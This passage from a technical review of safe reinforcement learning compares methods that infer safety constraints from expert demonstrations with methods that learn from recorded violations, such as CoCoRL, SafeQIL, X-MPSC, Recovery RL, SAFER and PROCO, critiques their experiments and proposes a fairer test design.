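| Demonstrations | Safe routes only | With inferred unsafe routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations would not distinguish the last three candidates, because they differ in two cells and no task has a shortcut that passes through just one of those cells.

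Chou and colleagues prove more generally that if the system moves at most Δ in one step, the learner can be certain only about forbidden states within Δ of the edge of the forbidden region. Any route that goes deeper also crosses this outer layer, which is enough to explain why the expert avoided the route. Parts of the outer layer can also remain uncertain. If the expert minimizes route length, a straight-line demonstration reveals no forbidden states, because no shorter route exists.

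### Several tasks, or unknown goals

A learner that sees only one task can easily forbid too much. If the only expert on the line drives to a goal at 0.3, any limit of 0.3 or higher fits what the learner has seen. A second expert with a goal at 0.6 rules out every limit below 0.6.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this effect. The tasks have different rewards, which the learner knows, but share one constraint. The learner alternates between two steps. It first trains a policy for each task to maximise reward under its current guess at the constraint, then updates the guess to penalise what these policies do and the experts don't. The learned constraint ends up forbidding behaviour that earns a high reward but that the experts avoid on every task.

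In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze to one of several goals. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so incurred a penalty that was hidden from the learner. A constraint learned from one task's demonstrations included walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Combining ten separately trained constraints didn't produce a usable maze either. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the real walls.

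Identifying the constraint completely would take far more data. The proof requires as many different experts as there are pairs of states and actions, so a system with 100 states and 4 actions would need 400 experts, and the constraint would have to keep each of them from doing better. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic and aim for a weaker guarantee. If there are enough training tasks and new tasks come from the same source, the learner will on average be about as safe as the experts.

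This method still needs the reward for each task. Nobody knows the reward for each human driver, since one may be in a hurry and another may like a smooth ride. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that doesn't need the rewards. It describes each driver by the average amounts of features such as time spent speeding or too close to other cars. The hidden costs are weighted sums of these features, with unknown weights and limits.

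Suppose one safe driver averages 4 seconds of speeding and 1 second of driving too close, and another averages 1 and 3 seconds. Whatever the weights are, a policy that averages 2.5 and 2 seconds has a cost halfway between theirs, so it respects any limit that both drivers respect. CoCoRL therefore accepts every policy in the convex hull of the demonstrations. This hull contains only safe policies because it covers averages and the limits apply to averages, whereas the hull in X-MPSC can contain unsafe states. As in any CMDP, a single drive can still exceed a limit.

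Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is justified without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and costs would make all the experts optimal and that policy unsafe. On the line, this means staying between 0 and the furthest position that an expert has visited. CoCoRL makes no assumption about which direction is dangerous, so it also excludes a policy with 1 second of speeding and 1 second of driving too close, which looks better than either of the two drivers but falls outside their hull. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task.

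In simulated driving at a crossroads, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. After learning from cars that turned left or right, it could drive straight on safely, and its constraints still worked when the other drivers became aggressive. When the hull was small, the search occasionally found no policy inside it. The car then switched to a default controller that stopped before the crossroads, which is safe but earns no reward. Methods that inferred a reward from the demonstrations usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

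### Scoring states by their likeness to demonstrations

Instead of inferring a constraint, a learner can simply prefer states that look like the expert's. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present a method of this kind, SafeQIL. A classifier learns to distinguish states in the demonstrations from states that the agent visits, and outputs a likeness score p between 0 and 1. The agent then learns from a mixture of the task reward r and a penalty:

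p · r + (1 − p) · log p

With r = 1, a state that scores 0.9 is worth 0.89, and one that scores 0.1 is worth −1.97. The agent can therefore pass through an unfamiliar state if it soon returns to familiar ones. A second rule discourages it from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in a similar state, so that it doesn't leave familiar states in pursuit of large imagined rewards.

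Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks by having people steer the robot with a keyboard. The agent received the task reward but never the cost. The table gives the average cost, with the reward in brackets. The third column shows VICRL, an earlier method that infers an explicit constraint.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
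| Reach goals | 49 (27.5) | 63 (21.9) | 34 (5.3) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within bounds | 392 (58.8) | 5 (26.3) | 29 (27.1) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons | 299 (19.5) | 35 (−14.1) | 70 (−3.8) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object | 245 (1.5) | 56 (−9.1) | 57 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL copied where people went without learning what they were avoiding. It cut safety costs by 30% to 93% compared with an unconstrained agent and avoided VICRL's worst losses of reward. But the humans it copied had no safety costs, and they earned more reward on three of the four tasks.

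The results are averages over only three training runs. Removing either the comparison with similar expert states or the limit on the value of unfamiliar states gave slightly lower costs on the goal task, though the results then varied far more between runs. The agent also learned by acting and received no signal when it did harm, so the safe demonstrations did not make its training safe.

### How far to trust the expert

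All these methods assume that the expert is safe. If an expert on the line carelessly wanders to 0.72, the learner counts everything up to 0.72 as safe. In CoCoRL, one unsafe demonstration can stretch the hull, and Lindner and colleagues name this as a main limitation. Kim and colleagues promise only that the learner will be about as safe as the experts, so it may be unsafe if they are.

Chou and colleagues also need the expert to be efficient. If an expert stops at 0.62 out of habit, the learner will infer that the limit is 0.62. Their method can allow for this if they know how inefficient the expert might be. If the expert could have earned at most 5% more, stopping at 0.7 puts the limit between 0.7 and 0.735. But an expert that stops at 0.62 could have earned 13% more, so the same 5% allowance would put the limit at 0.651 or below and exclude the true value of 0.7. When people drove a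 simulated car between trees, Chou and colleagues treated routes that improved on the driver's by at least 10% as certainly unsafe and gave the rest a probability of being unsafe. The method still found a useful constraint, but with the largest error of all their experiments.

Imperfect demonstrations do less harm to the method of Kim and colleagues, who added random noise to their experts' actions on two tasks with one constraint each. The learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy was as safe as the noisy expert and earned more reward. CoCoRL can learn a safe policy from inefficient experts, but it needs efficient ones to reach the best safe policy, because inefficient drivers leave the hull small.

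Experts can also act on a false belief. If a sign on the line wrongly gives the limit as 0.65, every expert will stop there, and demonstrations from ten tasks will support the wrong limit as strongly as demonstrations from one. More demonstrations help only if some experts know the sign is wrong.

The last assumption is that the learner's car brakes like the expert's. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those where it has already happened. In the braking example, good drivers never pass the 6 m mark at 4 m/s, so the learner marks all positions beyond it as forbidden at that speed. This is useful because the constraint accounts for momentum without the learner having to model it. But the constraint depends on the expert's brakes as well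 as the wall. On ice, the car would have to brake at the 2 m mark, but the learned constraint would still let it drive on at 4 m/s. With better brakes, the same constraint would be needlessly strict.

### When violations are necessary

An agent can learn a constraint without violations if somebody writes it down, if it can measure a quantity that indicates approaching danger and has a known maximum rate of change, or if an expert who knows the constraint gives up something valuable to respect it. Without any of these, finding out which states are unsafe requires violations. For example, a robot whose sensors don't register voltage detects no change as its gripper approaches an exposed live wire, so the first signal is the damage. A recorded accident from another robot would serve just as well, which is a reason to collect unsafe data once and share them.

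Safe data are nearly always enough to learn the dynamics, provided the system behaves similarly outside the region they cover. Safe and unsafe data therefore complement each other more than the split between methods suggests. A few violations could show where a hazard is, and plentiful safe data could show how early the agent must turn away from it.

The table lists the data the main methods used. The amounts are not directly comparable because the tasks differ and a run can contain hundreds of steps.

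| Method | Type of data | Amount used | Labels or measurements | Given in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | practice runs with failures | 50,000 to 1 million steps | violation flags | a less dangerous practice task |
| Recovery RL | steps with deliberate violations | 6,000 to 20,000 steps | violation flags | a way to provoke violations |
| Barrier learning (Castellano and colleagues) | random trials with damage | 2 million episodes | violation flags | list of states and actions |
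| TraCeS | safe and unsafe runs | about 2,600 to 8,800 runs | labels on whole or partial runs | share of runs that must be acceptable |
| SafeMIL | unsafe and unlabelled runs | 50 unsafe, 200 unlabelled | "unsafe" on the 50 runs | no rewards or costs |
| LS3 | successes and violations | 50 runs of each for navigation | success and violation labels | no formula for the constraint |
| SOOPER, trained offline | recorded steps | 25,000 or 2 million | measured costs | definition of cost and its limit |
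| Safety layer | random actions | 1,000 episodes | readings of a safety signal | the signal and its limit |
| SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues) | trials that start from a safe seed | at least one safe option to start | measured values | threshold and smoothness |
| SafeMDP (Turchetta and colleagues) | safe exploration | 525 rounds | measured heights | threshold, smoothness and dynamics |
| SAVED | successful runs | about 20 for one navigation task | success | a test for the constraint |
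| X-MPSC | runs of a backup controller | 8,000 samples | none | limits on states, backup controller |
| Route inference (Chou and colleagues) | efficient expert runs | 4 on the small grid | none | cost of each route, dynamics |
| Multi-task inference (Kim and colleagues) | expert runs | 10 maze tasks | none | reward for each task, family of constraints |
| CoCoRL (Lindner and colleagues) | safe expert runs | about 200 for driving | none | relevant features |
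| SafeQIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros) | safe human runs | 40 per task | task rewards | no costs or constraint |

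## Experiments that compare the two approaches

Testing which kind of data makes an agent safer requires changing only the data. In the most direct comparison so far, Gronauer and colleagues tested X-MPSC, which starts from safe data, against SQRL and the safety layer, which they pre-trained on data with deliberate violations. The comparison changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the data.

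### X-MPSC against SQRL and the safety layer

Gronauer and colleagues ran every method five times on each of their four simulated tasks. The baselines included SQRL, the safety layer, CPO, LBPO (a method based on barrier functions), and Lag-TRPO (a standard algorithm with an adjustable weight on cost). Each episode ended at the first violation.

Even without a prior model, X-MPSC had far fewer violations than the baselines, except on the drone task, where the safety layer did about as well. Adding a prior model whose parameters were 20% off cut X-MPSC's violations to about a tenth without lowering its reward. Among the baselines, SQRL was usually the safest and Lag-TRPO earned the highest rewards.

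| Task | X-MPSC's violations with the prior model | Its reward without the prior model | What the prior model added to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | none | clearly below Lag-TRPO | a large gain |
| Cart-pole | some | close to the best baseline | no reported gain |
| Two-joint arm | some | clearly below Lag-TRPO | a slight gain |
| Drone | almost none | close to the best baseline | a slight gain |

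### Was the comparison fair?

The totals cover violations during training, and the paper does not mention adding the violations that the researchers provoked to pre-train SQRL and the safety layer. If the totals leave those out, they understate the two baselines' violations, and counting them would widen X-MPSC's lead because its backup controllers recorded no violations.

The test also favoured X-MPSC by giving it the constraint as a formula, while SQRL had to learn it from flags. This can't be the whole explanation, because the safety layer also works with a limit that the designer supplies, and it still did worse than X-MPSC on three of the four tasks. But the safety layer looks only one step ahead and has no safe place to return to.

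SQRL didn't look far ahead. Gronauer and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.5 and 0.7 and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, the critic flags a violation that is sure to happen up to six steps ahead, which is 0.12 seconds on the drone. With 0.5 and 0.3, it flags one only a step ahead. X-MPSC also planned only four to nine steps ahead, but each plan had to end in the terminal set. A discount factor of 0.9 or more would have given SQRL a better chance on systems with momentum.

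The amount of tuning also differed. On the pendulum, the researchers tried 27 settings for each version of X-MPSC, six for SQRL and four for the safety layer. On the other tasks, they tried between two and four for X-MPSC. They reported only the best setting for each method, so the results leave out the violations from all the other runs, though these would also have done damage on a real machine.

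X-MPSC also learned its tasks with an efficient algorithm that trains the policy partly on simulated runs. CPO, LBPO, Lag-TRPO and the safety layer learn only from real runs, and mostly from the latest ones, so they need more steps in the real environment and have more chances to fail. SQRL reuses old data and learned quickly, so this objection applies less to it.

The tasks suited X-MPSC. They had between 2 and 12 state variables, and every constraint was a set of simple limits, the only kind its planner can handle.

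The experiment is good evidence that a planner with a known constraint and a safe set to return to can beat a short-horizon critic on small systems. It is much weaker evidence about the relative value of safe and unsafe data, because it didn't test X-MPSC with violations in its training data or SQRL with the constraint. The Recovery RL experiments couldn't measure how much unsafe data helps either, because all the methods with a safety critic shared the same unsafe data.

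### LS3 against Recovery RL

In an earlier comparison, from 2021, Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3, which learns a safe set, against three baselines. They used three simulated tasks with camera images and ran each ten times. The first baseline was the standard algorithm SAC, starting from demonstrations, with a penalty for violations. The second added Recovery RL, which trains a critic on violations, to the first. The third, AWAC, learned from all the recorded data before continuing online.

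The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in success or in a violation. On the reaching task, a two-joint arm had to avoid a forbidden zone. On the pushing task, a robot had to push three blocks without pushing any off the table.

| Method | Reaching: success | Reaching: violations | Pushing: success | Pushing: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC from demonstrations | 50% | 15% | 43% | 3% |
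| SAC with Recovery RL | 47% | 14% | 47% | 5% |
| AWAC | 26% | 40% | 1% | 14% |
| LS3 without its safe set | 74% | 25% | 37% | 12% |
| LS3 | 87% | 10% | 65% | 11% |

On the third task, steering a point around an obstacle, LS3 succeeded in 99% of episodes and had violations in 0.5%. Recovery RL had violations in 0.1%, but it succeeded less often.

Which method looks safer depends on the measure. The Recovery RL paper uses successes per violation. Dividing the average success rates in the table by the average violation rates gives 8.5 for LS3 and 3.3 for Recovery RL on the reaching task. On the pushing task, Recovery RL gets 8.6, LS3 gets 6.1, and SAC without a recovery policy gets 13.

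Wilcox and colleagues attribute the baselines' low violation rates to their low success rates, because an agent that rarely gets near the blocks has little chance to push one off the table. This is plausible, but failing at a task doesn't always prevent violations. Without its safe set, LS3 succeeded less often than Recovery RL on the pushing task but had more than twice as many violations.

Recovery RL's settings may have limited its performance. The researchers tried three or four pairs of settings per task and kept the best-performing pair. For the reaching task, they kept a discount factor of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.7. A violation certain to happen at the next step then has a value of 0.55, below the threshold, so even a perfect critic would flag the danger only at the last moment or not at all. That is too late for an arm with momentum, which may be why adding Recovery RL lowered violations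 on this task only from 15% to 14%.

Both agents had safe and unsafe data, so the experiment doesn't compare the two kinds of data. Recovery RL's critic trained on all the recorded data, and LS3's violation classifier needs examples of violations. Comparing LS3 with a version that lacks the safe set is more informative, since both use the same planner and violation classifier. Adding the safe set reduced violations from 25% to 10% on the reaching task and from 1.9% to 0.5% on the navigation task. On the pushing task, it hardly changed the violation rate but raised the success rate from 37% to 65%. Successful runs therefore added something that the classifier had not learned from violations.

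In the physical test, a surgical robot had to guide one end of a cable to a target without letting the cable or its arm touch an obstacle. The researchers recorded 420 successful demonstrations and 150 partly random runs. LS3 soon became more efficient than the demonstrations. SAC didn't learn the task, with or without Recovery RL, and both versions had more constraint violations than LS3. Each method had only three repetitions.

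### Skills learned with and without bad examples

In the same period, other researchers began varying the data within a single method. In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) studied robots that learn general skills from recordings of many tasks before they learn a new one.

They started from an earlier method called PARROT, which trains an invertible neural network to turn a list of random numbers, z, into an action suited to the current camera image. After training, typical values of z, which are near zero, produce actions like those in successful recordings. On a new task, the agent learns which z to choose instead of which motor commands to send, so even its first attempts resemble useful behaviour.

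Slack and colleagues trained PARROT only on safe steps from successful runs, so its training data contained no unsafe actions. Networks trained this way sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. The researchers found that PARROT did assign high likelihood to many unsafe actions.

SAFER adds the unsafe steps as examples of what to avoid. Its contrastive training maximises

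E[ log p(a⁺ | s, c) − λ · log p(a⁻ | s, c) ] − D

a⁺ is a safe recorded action, a⁻ is an unsafe one, and p is the probability the network assigns to each. The first term makes safe actions more likely, and the second makes unsafe ones less likely. The variable c is a short summary of recent images, which can include things not visible in the current image, such as an obstacle behind the gripper. The last term, D, keeps c close to a standard bell curve. Because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, the second term could grow indefinitely. Slack and colleagues gave that term a weight λ of at most 0.0001 and froze it if it started to diverge.

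After training, the researchers limited how far z could move from zero so that at most 15% of the recorded actions within that limit were unsafe.

In the simulated test tasks, which were inspired by the game Operation, a robot arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. The recordings came from a million steps of scripted attempts with added noise. The agent then practised each of six difficult tasks for 50,000 steps, receiving a reward for success but no signal for violations. The table gives the number of violations during practice, with the success rate in brackets.

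| Task | PARROT | PARROT with the variable c | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,332 (0%) | 5,929 (5%) | 610 (21%) |
| 2 | 307 (13%) | 1,576 (24%) | 51 (87%) |
| 3 | 13 (26%) | 1,039 (27%) | 10 (89%) |
| 4 | 541 (16%) | 5,056 (1%) | 455 (28%) |
| 5 | 2,414 (34%) | 2,796 (7%) | 1,707 (54%) |
| 6 | 932 (6%) | 2,085 (12%) | 7 (83%) |

The comparison with the version in the middle column is the closest to a controlled one, because that version differs from SAFER mainly in having no unsafe examples. SAFER had 85% fewer violations than that version over the six tasks. It had 73% fewer than plain PARROT, though on tasks 3 and 4 the difference could be due to chance. Good examples alone did not make the agent safer overall. Ordinary SAC, which had no recordings to learn from, committed slightly fewer violations than PARROT, but it almost never completed a task.

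Besides the contrastive training, SAFER differs from the version in the middle column in two ways. It trained on more data, since it had the unsafe steps as well as the safe ones. It also used unsafe examples to limit z, and this limit may have prevented some violations by itself. The experiment therefore shows the value of unsafe data for the whole method, but doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive training.

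When Slack and colleagues trained PARROT to also copy the unsafe steps from successful runs, it committed more violations and succeeded less often. The unsafe steps helped only when they were labeled as mistakes in training.

### How many crashes does a critic need?

Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023), in *ConBaT*, varied the number of recorded crashes. Their base policy is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It includes a world model and learns to imitate safe drives. In a second phase, a critic learns to give each state a safety score, positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. When an action would lead to a negative score, the car changes the action slightly until the score is acceptable.

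Only whole runs have labels. Every state in a safe run counts as safe, and the last state of a run that crashes counts as unsafe. Because nobody knows when a crash became unavoidable, training uses no labels for roughly the 30 steps before it. A smoothness rule fills this gap by penalising any drop in the score of more than 10% in one step. The score must therefore start to fall well before the crash, as in a barrier function.

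In the first test, a small simulated race car had to stay on its track for 1,000 steps. The full training set contained about 230 crashes.

| Share of the crashes used | Crashes in 128 test drives | Average length of a drive (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 128 | 175 |
| 5% | 7 | 945 |
| 10% | 5 | 960 |
| 25% | 2 | 983 |
| 50% | 5 | 960 |
| 100% | 1 | 991 |

Training the critic on about a dozen crashes was enough to prevent most accidents, and further crashes brought only small and irregular improvements. However, comparing these results with the first row overstates what the dozen crashes contributed. The first row's results are identical to those of the base policy, so it describes a car without any critic. A better control would have been a critic trained on safe runs alone, for example with artificial unsafe states like the ones Castañeda and colleagues created.

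The second test used a car with a laser scanner in a map of a real office. The base policy crashed in 35% of test drives. ConBaT reduced this to 18% when trained on all 2,131 recorded crashes. When trained on only 21, it was safer than the base policy and nearly all the other methods. With 106, it was safer than all the other methods, several of which had learned by driving into walls many times.

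Without the smoothness rule, the critic trained on the same labels made the car crash in 63% of drives, much more often than with no critic. Giving the rule too much weight removed the critic's benefit. So the usefulness of a recorded crash depends heavily on what the learner assumes about the steps before it.

Meng and colleagues also report that the final system performed better when the world model trained on both safe and unsafe drives, but they give no figures. The policy itself still copied only safe drives, which fits SAFER's finding that a policy should not imitate unsafe examples.

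### Taking the violations out of a dataset

The 2026 experiments test safe-only data more directly. They concern offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns entirely from a fixed dataset, without acting during training. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took datasets for 17 simulated tasks and removed all the unsafe data. Twelve of the tasks involve steering robots among hazards, and the other five have a speed limit.

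The remaining data still contained states from which a violation was unavoidable, as recordings would if a supervisor stopped each one just before a collision. A learner that treats every recorded state as safe will treat these states as safe too.

Six existing methods did badly on these data. Copying the recorded actions produced unsafe policies on all 17 tasks, as did FISOR, which is designed to estimate the safe set and then maximise reward inside it. The data contained no violations from which FISOR could learn which states to exclude, so it maximised reward alone.

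The researchers' method, PROCO, replaces the missing violations with a description of the constraint in words:

1. A language model turns the description into a cost function that is deliberately too strict, so that states close to a violation count as unsafe too.
2. PROCO checks this function against the data. It must recognise all of 100 recorded violations, which the researchers kept for this purpose, and must not reject too many safe states. If it fails, the language model tries again.
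3. An ensemble learns the dynamics from the safe data and simulates short runs from recorded states. PROCO keeps only the runs that end up breaking the constraint.
4. A critic learns from the recorded and simulated data which states lead unavoidably to a violation. For simulated steps, it uses the worst of the ensemble's predictions.

An existing algorithm can then use this critic in place of its own. The table shows how adding PROCO changed the results of three such algorithms. A policy counts as safe if its scaled cost is at most 1, which corresponds to 10 units of cost per episode. Rewards are scaled to their range in the dataset.

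| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 10.7 → 0.6 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 7.0 → 1.4 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 5.0 → 0.7 | 0.38 → 0.11 |

The policies were much safer but earned much less reward, and some probably avoided hazards by doing very little. PROCO also had the advantage of the description and the 100 violations, which the other methods did not receive. The policies were less safe without the check against those violations, so the method was not really learning from safe data alone.

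A more direct comparison of training with and without unsafe data used a four-legged robot that had to move around a circle without crossing two boundaries. When trained without unsafe data, FISOR crossed them often and PROCO never did. PROCO also performed about as well as a version of FISOR trained on a large amount of unsafe data. On this task, a description of the constraint and a model of the dynamics could replace recorded violations. This fits the X-MPSC results, in which the agent also had the constraint and learned only the dynamics.

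Xue and colleagues then put back 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the unsafe data. PROCO was much safer than FISOR when unsafe data were scarce. With all the unsafe data, leaving PROCO out brought more reward but less safety. Surprisingly, PROCO itself became moderately less safe as it received more examples of violations. The researchers suspect this happened because part of its training copies recorded actions, including unsafe ones. PARROT had the same problem with unsafe examples.

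### Safe steps and safe runs

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that copying safe data fails. In its experiments, copying the truly safe runs met the cost limit on eight of nine tasks. The results probably differ because Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data but left in states that lead to violations. *Certified Safety Curation* used only complete safe runs, which include the braking that made them safe.

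The paper also explains why choosing good steps differs from choosing good runs. Many offline algorithms copy every run but give more weight to actions that look better than average. Suppose one recorded car passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right. Each step of both runs is sensible, but a policy that starts left and then copies the second car's steps may hit the pillar. On two of the harder tasks, none of the nine settings that reweighted single steps met the limit. On an easier task they sometimes met it, with more reward than copying selected runs but a smaller margin below the limit.

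Selecting whole safe runs still requires a way to tell them apart from unsafe ones. A few labelled violations can help with this, even if the agent never trains on them as examples of what to do.

In a test with 50 unsafe runs on a circling task, *OSIL* became gradually less safe as its unlabelled set shrank from 673 runs to 100, although it still did better than the other methods. Its loss term that groups steps from the same piece of a run lowered costs on every task except swimming. Quessy and colleagues always used equal numbers of successes and violations when they compared sources of demonstrations, so their results can't show which ratio works best.

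### How to design a fair test

A fair test would separate the effect of the data from that of the prior knowledge by testing every combination of the two. The learning algorithm, networks and backup policy would stay the same throughout.

| | Constraint given as a formula | Constraint known only through flags |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data only | as in X-MPSC and SAVED | copying safe runs, or treating unfamiliar states as unsafe |
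| Safe and unsafe data | the same planner, with violations added to the model's training data | as in SQRL and Recovery RL |

The difference between the two rows would measure the value of unsafe data, and the difference between the columns would measure the value of knowing the constraint. Published comparisons usually compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, which mixes the two effects. The total amount of data would also have to stay the same, so researchers would replace some safe steps with unsafe ones instead of adding more.

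The comparison would count all violations, including those committed during pre-training and while tuning the settings. Suppose one method needs 500 recorded violations and then commits 20 on each new task, while another needs none but commits 100 per task. For a single task, the totals are 520 and 100, but if the first method can reuse its recordings, it has the lower total from the seventh task on. A test should therefore report the recorded violations and the violations per task separately. It should also state how much harm each violation does, since a crash in a simulator does none.

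The constraints should vary in shape. A limit on a joint's angle suits X-MPSC, whereas an obstacle in the middle of a room suits methods that learn from flags. A limit that depends on speed would reveal the failures of methods that look only one step ahead. Some tasks should include a hazard that the sensors don't register until the agent touches it, and others should limit the total time the agent spends near people.

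Experiments also need to report reward alongside safety, since an agent that stands still rarely violates a constraint. The clearest comparison would be to tune each method to reach the same reward and then count violations.

Finally, measuring a low violation rate takes many episodes. An agent that completes 300 episodes without a violation could still have a true violation rate of up to 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 such episodes. Running that many is easy in a simulator but slow on a real robot, where most of these methods have had only a handful of runs or none.
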